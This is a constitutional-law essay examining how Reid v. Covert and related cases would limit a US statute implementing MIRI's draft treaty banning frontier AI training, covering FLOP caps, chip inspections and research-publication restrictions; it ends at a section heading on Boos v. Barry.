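# Reid v. Covert and the Bill of Rights limits on a treaty ban on frontier AI training

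## What a treaty ban on AI training would require

In the United States, the president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, part of the "supreme Law of the Land", so a treaty can override state law. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, and lawyers usually cite Reid v. Covert (1957) for that limit. The leading opinion in that case held that the government must follow the Bill of Rights even when it acts under an international agreement.

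Most treaties don't raise Bill of Rights questions, because they regulate what governments do with tariffs, borders or warheads. A treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise them immediately, because private companies build the most capable AI systems on hardware they own or rent, and their researchers publish and teach. To comply, the government would have to forbid certain computations, send inspectors into private buildings and punish people for some kinds of research.

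### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors halting work toward superintelligence, has drafted such a treaty. The first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters state that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses, but the draft has fifteen articles with definitions, thresholds and deadlines, so it is detailed enough to test against the Constitution.

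Article IV requires each country to prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run. The treaty's definitions count any training of an AI that existed before the treaty took effect as post-training, so companies could keep their present models but could train them further only up to the lower cap.

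These caps are below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters use as a reference point, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a later version, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, four of which set a strict cap on training. MIRI's cap is the lowest at 10^24 FLOP, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27.

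The drafters chose a low cap to leave a margin, because nobody can predict before training what a system will be able to do. Algorithms also improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a system as capable as one from a 10^27 run today.

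Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, training stays lawful, but the government must report each run in advance to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and agency staff get supervised access to the data. Under the operative text, the agency can refuse a run if it lacks sufficient access to the data. A run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, but the agency can extend its review by giving notice, and the text sets no limit on the number of extensions. In practice a developer would have to wait for permission, so the rule looks more like a license than a notice requirement, although the commentary by If Anyone Builds It describes this band as "reporting but not approval". Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither report nor approval.

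The chip rules are meant to make the training rules enforceable. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a processor commonly used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Breaking the training ban while staying under the hardware limit would therefore be very slow.

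Article V gives each country 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate every covered chip cluster and bring it into sites declared to the agency. Each country must also hand over a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Article VI extends monitoring to the factories that make AI chips. Article VII provides for continuous verification inside the declared sites, by means that may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If the agency cannot tell whether chips are doing prohibited work, their operator must switch them off.

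Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites suspected of breaking the treaty. A majority of the agency's Executive Council can order one. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and its quorum is two thirds, or ten members. If a majority means a majority of those present, six votes could send inspectors to an American data center over US objections.

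Article VIII restricts research into more powerful training methods and more efficient AI chips, because caps on computation would stop working if better algorithms let small training runs match large ones. The restriction covers publishing and teaching as well as laboratory work. Article IX obliges each country to set up or empower an agency to penalize violators of these limits.

MIRI's technical governance team revised the text in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The new version keeps the article numbers but moves the thresholds into the definitions in Article II. It also replaces the 15-member council with one that begins with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. Inspectors from both countries must be physically present for every run above 10^22 FLOP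 and approve it in writing. A Chinese official could therefore veto an American company's training run in Texas, and the American government could block any challenge inspection on its own soil.

### Why Congress would have to act

Nearly every duty in the draft treaty falls on a "Party", which means a state. Article I reads "Each Party shall prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. In Article IV, each country agrees not to run training above the caps and not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. If an American company trained a 10^25 model the day after ratification, with no new federal law in place, the United States would break its promise to other countries. Whether the company had broken any law would depend on whether the treaty is self-executing, meaning that courts apply it as domestic law without a further act of Congress.

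The leading modern case is Medellín v. Texas (2008). Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they never did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of other Mexican nationals. President George W. Bush then directed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum bound Texas.

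Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on the treaty's wording. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. He read this phrase as a promise of later action by the political branches, not an order to judges. The Charter's remedy for noncompliance supported this reading, since it sends the complaining country to the Security Council rather than a domestic court. He also held that a president acting alone cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law.

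The draft treaty is probably not self-executing, although one part of Roberts's reasoning supports the opposite reading. He noted that the Charter's article does not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply, and the draft treaty uses "shall" throughout. But the verb that follows is "prohibit", and a government prohibits private conduct by making law. The strongest evidence is Article IX, which obliges each country to "enact or amend legal statutes" so that it can impose penalties. The enforcement articles, XI and XII, also resemble the Charter because they rely on a council and the responses of other states.

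The November revision drops most of the "shall"s, so the same sentence now reads "Each Party prohibits and prevents". The present tense seems a weak basis for arguing that the treaty itself imposes the ban, because the same article goes on to say that each country implements its obligations.

A few clauses look more like rules that a judge could apply directly. Article IV permits each country "and entities within its jurisdiction" to conduct training runs below 10^22 FLOP without the agency's oversight, and a company might invoke that permission against a stricter state law. The revised Article X makes contract terms that would silence whistleblowers "void and unenforceable". The Senate can remove doubt about whether courts may apply such clauses directly when it consents to the treaty, as it did in 1992 by declaring the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights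 not self-executing.

Even if the Senate wanted the whole treaty to take effect without further legislation, Congress would still have to legislate on punishment and funding. American courts and treatise writers have long assumed that a treaty cannot create a federal crime on its own, so prison terms and fines would need a statute. The Constitution also allows the Treasury to spend money only under an appropriation made by law, and the treaty would require money for agency dues, a domestic enforcement office, and any compensation for chip owners.

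A treaty ban on AI training would almost certainly require an implementing statute, an act of Congress that turns a treaty promise into rules for people and companies. The commentary to Article V cites two earlier ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Congress could probably enact most of the statute without relying on the treaty for power, because large data centers and chip sales fall within its authority over interstate and foreign commerce. The Bill of Rights would limit the statute whether or not Congress relied on the treaty.

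The statute is harder to write because the treaty's limits can change. The agency's director-general can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the definition of a covered chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. American courts would not necessarily treat such a change as law.

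In Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification, about how much of the pesticide methyl bromide countries could still use, were not law that federal judges could enforce. If an international agency lowered a treaty's cap on AI training, Congress would likewise have to pass the new cap or authorize an American agency to adopt it by regulation to make it binding. If Congress instead made the international agency's future decisions binding automatically, opponents could object that it had given lawmaking power to a foreign body. If the ban were criminal, they could also question whether a company had fair warning of the limit.

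### Executive agreements and later statutes

A president who could not get the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, might use an executive agreement, an international agreement made without that vote. Congress approves many of these by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, and an agreement approved this way can have the force of a statute. Others rest on the president's own powers and are weaker. In United States v. Guy W. Capps (1953), a dispute over Canadian seed potatoes, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement that conflicted with an existing statute, and the Supreme Court later affirmed on another ground. MIRI's November text is called an "Agreement" instead of a "Treaty", but the title does not determine which procedure American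 law requires.

According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), 17 senators, all Democrats, wrote to President Donald Trump in September 2026 asking him to pursue common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. That is 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty needs if all senators vote, and signing a letter is easier than voting for a treaty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The same report describes an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed it in a television interview, and no written statement from the talks contains it. Such an understanding may influence governments, but a court would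 have no text to apply to a company.

Congress could still repeal a treaty ban after it became law. Statutes and self-executing treaties have equal rank, so when they conflict, courts apply whichever came later. The Supreme Court stated this later-in-time rule in Whitney v. Robertson (1888), ruling against importers of Dominican sugar who relied on a treaty to avoid a duty that Congress had imposed. Judges first try to read the two as consistent, but if Congress clearly means to depart from an earlier treaty, its statute prevails within the United States.

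A later Congress could therefore legalize large training runs by ordinary majorities and the president's signature, without waiting out the 12 months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV requires. The United States would still be bound under international law, so other countries could treat it as in breach. Article XII of the revised text lets them respond with measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, attacks on AI hardware. Because a treaty has the same rank as a statute, and no statute can suspend the Bill of Rights, ratification cannot cure a constitutional defect.

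### Three amendments and three levels of review

The First and Fourth Amendments are among those that matter most for the draft treaty. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, which includes publishing and teaching scientific work. Whether it also protects training a model is an open question. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for warrants, and it covers business premises as well as homes.

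Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation, or force people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. It also may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A criminal law violates due process if it is so vague that people can't tell what it forbids or officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

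Article II of the draft treaty provides that unauthorized development beyond the Article IV limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This is a convenient rule of evidence between states, but a criminal statute that copied it and made the aim part of the offense would also raise a due process problem, because prosecutors must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

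When someone challenges a law under the First Amendment or the due process clause, the outcome often depends on how much justification the court demands. Judges use three main levels of review.

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. It usually loses, though in Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that stops judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money.

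Intermediate scrutiny requires that a law serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It applies, for instance, when a law regulates conduct for reasons unrelated to expression but incidentally limits some speech. In United States v. O'Brien (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed the cards to run the draft and the law did not target his message.

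Rational-basis review, the easiest test for a law to pass, applies to ordinary economic regulation. It requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. In Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma restriction on opticians based on reasons the legislature might have had, without asking for proof that it had them.

The choice among these tests could decide a challenge to a training cap. Under rational-basis review, Congress could act on a contested prediction that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to present evidence of the danger and explain why the cap must be 10^24 FLOP when two other proposals would allow training runs a thousand times larger. Courts also apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before publication.

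Under the Fourth Amendment, a court asks whether a search is reasonable, which usually depends on whether the inspectors had a warrant. For regulatory inspections, an administrative warrant may be enough. A court can issue one under a neutral inspection plan, without suspicion of a crime. Under the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, the usual question is whether the government owes the owner compensation. A research ban that violates the First Amendment is unenforceable, but a rule that takes a company's chips for a public purpose can stand if the government pays.

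The table gives the draft treaty's provisions by article and the constitutional objections that a statute carrying them out would have to meet.

| Provision of the draft treaty | What the statute would do to private parties | Amendment and likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV: ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Forbid companies and laboratories to run the training | First, if training counts as speech; Fifth, if the cap can change without fair warning |
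| Article IV: advance reports for runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Compel disclosure of code and access to data; make developers wait | First (compelled speech, prior restraint); Fourth (search of records); Fifth (trade secrets, self-incrimination) |
| Article V: covered chip clusters in declared sites within 120 days | Force owners to register chips and in some cases move them | Fifth (taking); Fourth (inspection during the move) |
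| Article VI: monitoring of chip production and sales | Put monitors in factories; halt production where monitoring is not feasible | Fourth (search); Fifth (taking) |
| Article VII: continuous verification of chip use | Install inspectors, cameras or sensors; switch off chips that the agency cannot verify | Fourth (search); Fifth (taking) |
| Article VIII: restricted research | Forbid certain research, publication and teaching | First (speech); Fifth (vagueness) |
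| Article IX: penalties for researchers | Impose fines or prison; in the revised text, also interview researchers | Fifth (due process, self-incrimination); First, where the offense is speech |
| Article X: challenge inspections | Open a suspected site at short notice | Fourth (search without an adequate warrant) |

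## Reid v. Covert: what the Court decided about treaties

Reid v. Covert joined two cases in which a military court had convicted an American serviceman's civilian wife of murdering him at an overseas post. The government defended the trials partly by pointing to its agreements with the countries where the killings took place. Lawyers now cite the passage in which Justice Hugo Black answered that defense.

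### The killings and the courts-martial

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, in 1953 on the airbase in England where they lived. The Air Force tried her for murder before a court-martial, a military court whose members were Air Force officers. Her lawyers argued that she had been insane. The court-martial convicted her and sentenced her to life in prison, but the Court of Military Appeals reversed the conviction because of errors about the insanity defense.

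While the military held her in a Washington jail for a possible second trial, her lawyers petitioned a federal court for habeas corpus, an order to free someone the government is holding unlawfully. The judge ruled that a civilian is entitled to a civilian trial and ordered her release. The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The Reid in the case's name was the jail's superintendent.

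Dorothy Smith killed her husband, an Army colonel, in Tokyo in 1952. A court-martial there convicted her despite considerable evidence that she was insane, and it too imposed a life sentence. The military courts upheld the conviction, and the Army sent her to a federal prison in West Virginia. Her father, retired general Walter Krueger, petitioned for habeas corpus on her behalf, and a federal judge denied the petition.

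The military claimed authority over both women under Article 2(11) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, in which Congress extended the code to everyone "accompanying the armed forces" outside the United States, subject to any treaty or agreement with the host country. An executive agreement of July 27, 1942, let American military courts exercise exclusive jurisdiction over crimes committed in Britain by American servicemen and their dependents. In return, the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to punish offenses against British law. A 1952 agreement with Japan had similar terms. The government therefore had both an international promise and a statute that helped to keep it, as it would if Congress passed a law to carry out the draft treaty on AI.

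A court-martial did not give the women two protections that a civilian court must provide in a murder case. The Fifth Amendment requires a grand jury to approve the charge. The Sixth Amendment and Article III of the Constitution require a jury trial.

### The Court reverses itself

The U.S. Supreme Court initially upheld both trials on June 11, 1956, in an opinion by Justice Tom Clark that Justices Stanley Reed, Harold Burton, Sherman Minton and John Marshall Harlan joined. Clark relied on In re Ross (1891), in which the Court upheld a seaman's murder conviction by an American consul in Japan, without a jury. He also relied on the Insular Cases, early twentieth-century decisions that let Congress govern places such as Puerto Rico and the Philippines without jury trials. He concluded that Americans whom the government tried abroad had no constitutional right to a jury, so Congress could choose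 any reasonable procedure.

Clark found courts-martial reasonable for practical reasons. The United States had forces in about 63 countries, and roughly a quarter of a million dependents and civilian workers accompanied them. The Army alone had court-martialed 2,280 civilians in six years, mostly for minor offenses. Clark also wrote that the case raised no question about how treaties relate to the Constitution.

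Chief Justice Earl Warren, Black and Justice William Douglas dissented in a short notice, saying they needed more time to write their opinions. Justice Felix Frankfurter reserved his vote, complaining that the rush at the end of the term left no time to study the old cases Clark relied on.

Over the summer Harlan decided he had been wrong. He moved to rehear the cases, and the four justices who had not joined the majority supported him. Minton had retired by then, and his successor, William Brennan, did not vote on the motion. After a second argument, the U.S. Supreme Court withdrew its earlier opinions and on June 10, 1957, held by six votes to two that the military could not try either woman.

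Warren, Douglas and Brennan joined Black's opinion. Frankfurter and Harlan agreed with the result but wrote separately on narrower grounds. Clark and Burton dissented, and Justice Charles Whittaker, who had replaced Reed, took no part. Black's opinion is therefore a plurality opinion, the leading opinion on the winning side when none has a majority.

Black first wrote that the federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so the Bill of Rights still binds it when it punishes a citizen abroad. He dismissed Ross as "a relic from a different era" and refused to extend the Insular Cases. This removed the basis for the 1956 ruling, but the government had also argued that Article 2(11) was a valid means of carrying out its agreements with Britain and Japan.

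### Missouri v. Holland and the Bricker Amendment

The treaty argument touched on a dispute that began with Missouri v. Holland (1920). In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that the law exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued a federal game warden, Ray Holland, arguing that wildlife was left to the states under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court upheld the 1918 law, seven to two.

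Under the Supremacy Clause of Article VI, federal statutes are supreme law if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties are supreme if made "under the Authority of the United States". In Missouri v. Holland, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes alarmed later readers by noting this difference and leaving open whether that authority required anything beyond the formal steps of making a treaty. He added that he did not mean the treaty power had no limits, but he did not say what they were.

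After the Second World War, opponents of the new United Nations human rights agreements feared that a president and two thirds of the Senate could use a treaty to change American law on almost anything. John Foster Dulles gave this fear some authority when he warned in a 1952 speech in Louisville that treaties could cut across the rights in the Bill of Rights. Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment to prevent this. Under one clause, a treaty provision that conflicted with the Constitution would have no force. Under a more contested clause, a treaty could become domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty, which would have undone Missouri v. Holland.

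Dulles was secretary of state by 1953, and he and President Dwight Eisenhower opposed Bricker's text because they thought it would cripple the conduct of foreign policy. The Senate rejected that text in February 1954. A milder substitute by Senator Walter George of Georgia then won 60 votes to 31, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The substitute kept the clause voiding treaties that conflict with the Constitution, the least disputed part of the proposal.

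Three years later Black reached the same result by interpreting the Constitution. The more ambitious part of Bricker's plan never became law, so Congress can still rely on a treaty to pass some statutes that it otherwise could not. A statute carrying out an AI treaty would seldom need this extra power, since the commerce power would support most of it.

### Black's argument on treaties

On rehearing, the government relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out the federal government's powers. It argued that if making the agreements was lawful, a law that carried them out must be lawful too. Black replied that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on any branch of government that is free from the Constitution's restraints.

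Black started with the text of the Supremacy Clause. Nothing in it suggests that treaties, or laws passed to carry them out, are exempt from the rest of the Constitution. He then used history to explain the difference in wording that Holmes had noticed. When the Constitution took effect, the United States already had important treaties made under the Articles of Confederation, including those that ended the Revolutionary War. Those treaties could not have been made "in Pursuance" of a constitution that did not yet exist, so, according to Black, the drafters chose wording that would keep them in force.

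The records of the Constitutional Convention support this account. In August 1787 James Madison proposed adding words to the clause so that nobody could doubt the force of existing treaties.

Black next relied on Article V, which requires two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention that the states request, to propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states to ratify it. If a treaty could authorize what the Constitution prohibits, the president and the Senate could change the Constitution without the House or the states. This is probably his best argument, since it would hold even if he were wrong about why Article VI is worded as it is.

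He also quoted Geofroy v. Riggs (1890), where the Court said that the treaty power does not extend "so far as to authorize what the Constitution forbids". In a footnote he cited four other decisions for the same point, the earliest from the 1850s.

Black also argued from the later-in-time rule, under which a newer federal statute prevails over an older treaty. He reasoned that it would be very strange if a treaty did not have to comply with the Constitution when it could be overridden by a statute that did. A defender of a broad treaty power could answer that the rule concerns only how treaties and statutes rank against each other, and that two kinds of law can have equal rank without having the same limits. The argument gives Black's conclusion some support but would not be enough to establish it alone.

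Black distinguished Missouri v. Holland, the obvious precedent against him, without criticizing it. He wrote that the Court in Holland had noted that the bird treaty did not conflict with any specific provision of the Constitution. Missouri objected only under the Tenth Amendment, which a valid treaty does not violate because the states gave the treaty power to the federal government.

Black read Holland to mean that a treaty may expand the subjects on which Congress can legislate but cannot remove a specific protection such as the right to a jury. The Court could have reconsidered Holland in Bond v. United States (2014), a prosecution under the chemical weapons statute, but the majority avoided the question by reading the statute narrowly.

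Under this distinction, a state that objected to an AI treaty because it wanted to keep its own data-center policy would be making Missouri's argument and would probably lose. A researcher who objected to a ban on publishing would be invoking a specific constitutional prohibition, as Covert and Smith did.

Black also rejected two possible ways around the rule. In a footnote, he wrote that an executive agreement cannot rank higher than a treaty, so the government would gain nothing by avoiding the Senate. He also wrote that if foreign commitments ever became impossible to meet within the Constitution, the answer was to amend it. He noted that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify each of the 22 amendments then in force. His opinion has no exception for emergencies outside an active battlefield, even though supporters of a treaty against superintelligence may think two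 years is too long.

### How binding the passage is

Only four justices signed the treaty passage. The other four who took part either decided the cases on different grounds or denied that treaties were at issue.

| Justices in 1957 | Vote | Treatment of the treaty argument |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Warren, Douglas, Brennan | Military trials of these civilians unconstitutional | Rejected it: no agreement frees Congress from the Constitution |
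| Frankfurter | Unconstitutional for dependents in peacetime capital cases | Did not rule on it; treated the agreements as resting on Congress's power over the armed forces |
| Harlan | Unconstitutional for dependents in peacetime capital cases | Found no relevant power except the one over the armed forces |
| Clark, Burton | Trials valid | Said the cases did not concern treaties and the Constitution |

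Frankfurter asked whether Congress's power to make rules for the "land and naval Forces" could reach soldiers' wives in capital cases in peacetime. He weighed the claimed military need against the right to a jury and found the need too weak. By the Army's figures, it had considered only 13 civilians overseas for trial by general court-martial for murder in seven years. The government warned that foreign countries might insist on trying the wives themselves, but Frankfurter would not assume that they would refuse to let the United States use some other kind of trial.

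Harlan came closer to Black on the source of Congress's power. He called it "begging the question" to rest the statute on the nation's sovereign power to deal with foreign countries. He thought a statute had to carry out a power in the Constitution, and the only one he could find for this statute was the power over the armed forces. If he had thought the agreements themselves could support the trials, he would have had to discuss them, and he did not. But he never adopted Black's statement that no treaty can displace a constitutional right.

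Under Marks v. United States (1977), when no opinion has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Read strictly, Reid therefore decided only that the military cannot try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime. Harlan made a similar point in 1960, writing that none of the reasoning in Reid had majority support.

The older cases Black cited don't contain a binding holding either. Geofroy v. Riggs concerned French citizens who claimed that a treaty with France let them inherit land in Washington. The Court ruled for them, so its sentence about what treaties cannot do was a dictum, a remark unnecessary to the decision. In The Cherokee Tobacco (1870), also cited in Black's footnote, the Court said even more bluntly that a treaty cannot change the Constitution, but it decided the case by applying a later tax statute.

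The Court's 1960 cases strengthened the rule, though they did not restate it. In one of them, *Kinsella v. United States ex rel. Singleton*, the defendant was Joanna Dial, the wife of a soldier in Baumholder, Germany. After one of their children died, she and her husband pleaded guilty before a court-martial to involuntary manslaughter, which did not carry the death penalty. The government accepted *Reid* but argued that it covered only capital cases. It also said it had agreements with many countries that permitted military trials, and nobody disputed that one applied in Germany.

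Clark, who had written the 1956 opinion and the 1957 dissent, wrote for the majority and ruled against the government. He held that Congress's power over the armed forces depends on whether a person belongs to them, not on how serious the crime is. He also considered the warning that the ruling would upset delicate arrangements abroad, and wrote that the government had identified no harm to foreign relations since Reid and had not claimed that discipline on the bases had suffered. Harlan and Frankfurter dissented.

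Justice Clark's majority opinion in Kinsella v. Singleton (1960) did not restate Justice Black's treaty argument from Reid, but it held the statute invalid as applied to Dial, a soldier's wife, even though an international agreement permitted her trial. That holding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a treaty can excuse a violation of the Bill of Rights. On the same day, the Court also held that the military could not try civilian employees overseas, in capital or noncapital cases.

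In Boos v. Barry (1988), a case about protests outside embassies, a majority of the Court adopted Black's sentence, quoting it and calling the principle well established. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, also included the rule in its summary of American law, the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law* (2018). Under section 307, American courts do not give a treaty provision domestic effect if doing so would violate individual constitutional rights.

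A judge hearing a challenge to an AI treaty would treat it as settled that a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, even though the opinion usually cited for this rule, Justice Black's, had only four votes. The rule is harder to apply to rights that depend on weighing interests. The women in Reid had a right to a jury and had not received one, so no agreement could make their trials adequate. Under the First Amendment, however, a court may ask whether the government's interest is compelling, and under the Fourth, whether a search is reasonable. Black did not decide whether a treaty can affect the answers to those questions.

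Reid also left the agreements themselves unchanged. The Court invalidated the use of a statute, and it had no power to release the United States from promises to other governments. In 1960 Clark noted that Congress had not provided any other way to try these cases, and Congress did not create a general one until the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000. Before that Act, some crimes by Americans on foreign bases went unpunished when the host country did not prosecute.

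Similarly, if an American court struck down the penalty for publishing research restricted by an AI treaty, the United States would still owe other countries a ban that it could not enforce.

The Senate has often tried to avoid conflicts between treaties and the Constitution before ratification. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it added a reservation that nothing in the convention required legislation that the Constitution prohibits. A similar reservation to an AI treaty would keep the United States from breaching it, but the other countries would know that the limits on research might not apply fully to Americans.

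### Who is protected, and where

The plurality relied on the fact that both women were citizens. Black wrote that the government's power over them was based on their American citizenship, which distinguished their cases from those about conquered territories. He did not decide what the Constitution guarantees to a foreigner outside the United States.

Harlan's approach has had more influence on that question. He would ask whether applying a particular guarantee would be "impracticable and anomalous," given the practical conditions in the place concerned and the available alternatives. He rejected both the idea that the Constitution stops at the border and the idea that every clause applies to citizens everywhere. Under his approach, an American abroad keeps constitutional rights, but not necessarily every procedure that comes with them at home.

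In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), American agents suspected a Mexican citizen of drug smuggling. After his arrest, they worked with Mexican police to search his homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the search, because he was a foreigner with no voluntary connection to the United States and the property was abroad. Chief Justice William Rehnquist read Reid as a decision about citizens and stressed how narrow its two concurrences were. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote for Rehnquist's opinion, also wrote separately, using Harlan's test to reason that requiring a warrant for a search in Mexico would be impracticable.

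Location can matter as much as citizenship. In Boumediene v. Bush (2008), the Court held five to four that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could seek habeas corpus because the United States had complete control of the base. Kennedy's majority opinion again drew on the practical reasoning in the Reid concurrences. Foreigners who live in the United States have much broader protection, including freedom of speech and the right to a jury in serious criminal cases.

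For organizations, the most relevant decision is Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020). Congress had offered money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Court held that this condition violated the First Amendment rights of American organizations. In 2020 it held, five to three, that the government could still impose the condition on their foreign affiliates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and that a separately incorporated affiliate is a separate legal person.

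In *Far, Free, Away?*, a 2022 note in the *Fordham International Law Journal*, Pracht argues that the Court should have recognized the effect on the American organizations. The affiliates shared the organizations' names, logos and missions, so the public could reasonably attribute the forced statements to the Americans. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar argument in dissent, writing that the case had always been about the rights of American organizations.

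The Bill of Rights also does not control foreign courts. Black acknowledged in a footnote in Reid that a foreign nation can try any American who breaks its laws on its territory. A month after Reid, in Wilson v. Girard (1957), the Court found no constitutional barrier to handing Japan an American soldier, William Girard, who had killed a Japanese woman on a firing range there. The United States claimed that he had acted on duty, which could have given it the first right to try him, but agreed to let Japan do so. A Japanese court gave him a suspended sentence.

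Munaf v. Geren (2008) applied the same principle to two American citizens whom an American-led military force was holding in Iraq on suspicion of crimes there. The Court held unanimously that they could file habeas petitions in American courts, but that judges could not use those petitions to block their transfer to Iraqi authorities for prosecution. An American who commits a crime abroad can therefore face a trial without American procedures, even if American soldiers hand them over.

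### A lab, its subsidiary and a foreign researcher

An American company that trains models in Texas would have the strongest claims against an AI treaty. Under Reid, it could challenge the implementing statute as if no treaty existed. Its noncitizen employees in Texas could also invoke the First Amendment against a ban on publishing.

The company would lose some protection if it moved its chips abroad. Suppose it rented a data center in Ireland and the Irish government let the treaty agency's inspectors into the building. Whether the inspection was lawful would depend on Irish law, because the Fourth Amendment limits only the American government and people acting for it.

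If American officials searched the site themselves, the company could probably still object that the search was unreasonable, but perhaps not that the officials lacked a warrant. The federal appeals court in New York made that distinction in 2008 in a case about searches of an American citizen's home and telephones in Kenya.

A separately incorporated Irish subsidiary would have a weaker First Amendment claim than its parent. Under the 2020 ruling, the subsidiary probably could not object on that ground if Congress restricted what it publishes abroad about training methods. The parent could still argue that the restriction in practice controlled its own speech, for instance if its American researchers had written the subsidiary's paper. The 2013 ruling would support that argument, which would be strongest if the statute also required the parent to enforce the restriction.

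A foreign researcher who works abroad for a foreign laboratory would normally have no First Amendment claim against American sanctions. But Americans who want to read the researcher's work have their own First Amendment rights. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American university might cite that case against a rule that blocked access to a foreign paper on training algorithms.

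The right to hear a foreign speaker in person is less secure. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), as Pracht recounts, the government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American universities had invited to lecture. The Court accepted that his audience had a First Amendment interest in debating him face to face, and that books and telephone calls could not fully replace this, but it deferred to Congress's power to exclude foreigners. The government could probably use the same power to keep out a foreign specialist in restricted AI research.

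American researchers who went abroad to continue work that the treaty restricts would also run risks. In Haig v. Agee (1981), the Court upheld the revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents overseas. The majority assumed that the First Amendment could apply abroad but treated the revocation as a response to his conduct and the danger it caused. The government would find it harder to describe publishing an algorithm as conduct.

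Even if the researcher kept the passport, the host country could prosecute. Article VIII of the draft treaty requires every member country to restrict the same research, so an American who published a restricted result while working in Singapore could be tried there if Singapore had joined. Neither Reid nor the First Amendment would be a defense in that court. If the researcher returned home first, Singapore would have to request extradition. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and an American court that had struck down the publication ban would have good reason to refuse.

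## Boos v. Barry: treaty duties as a reason to limit speech

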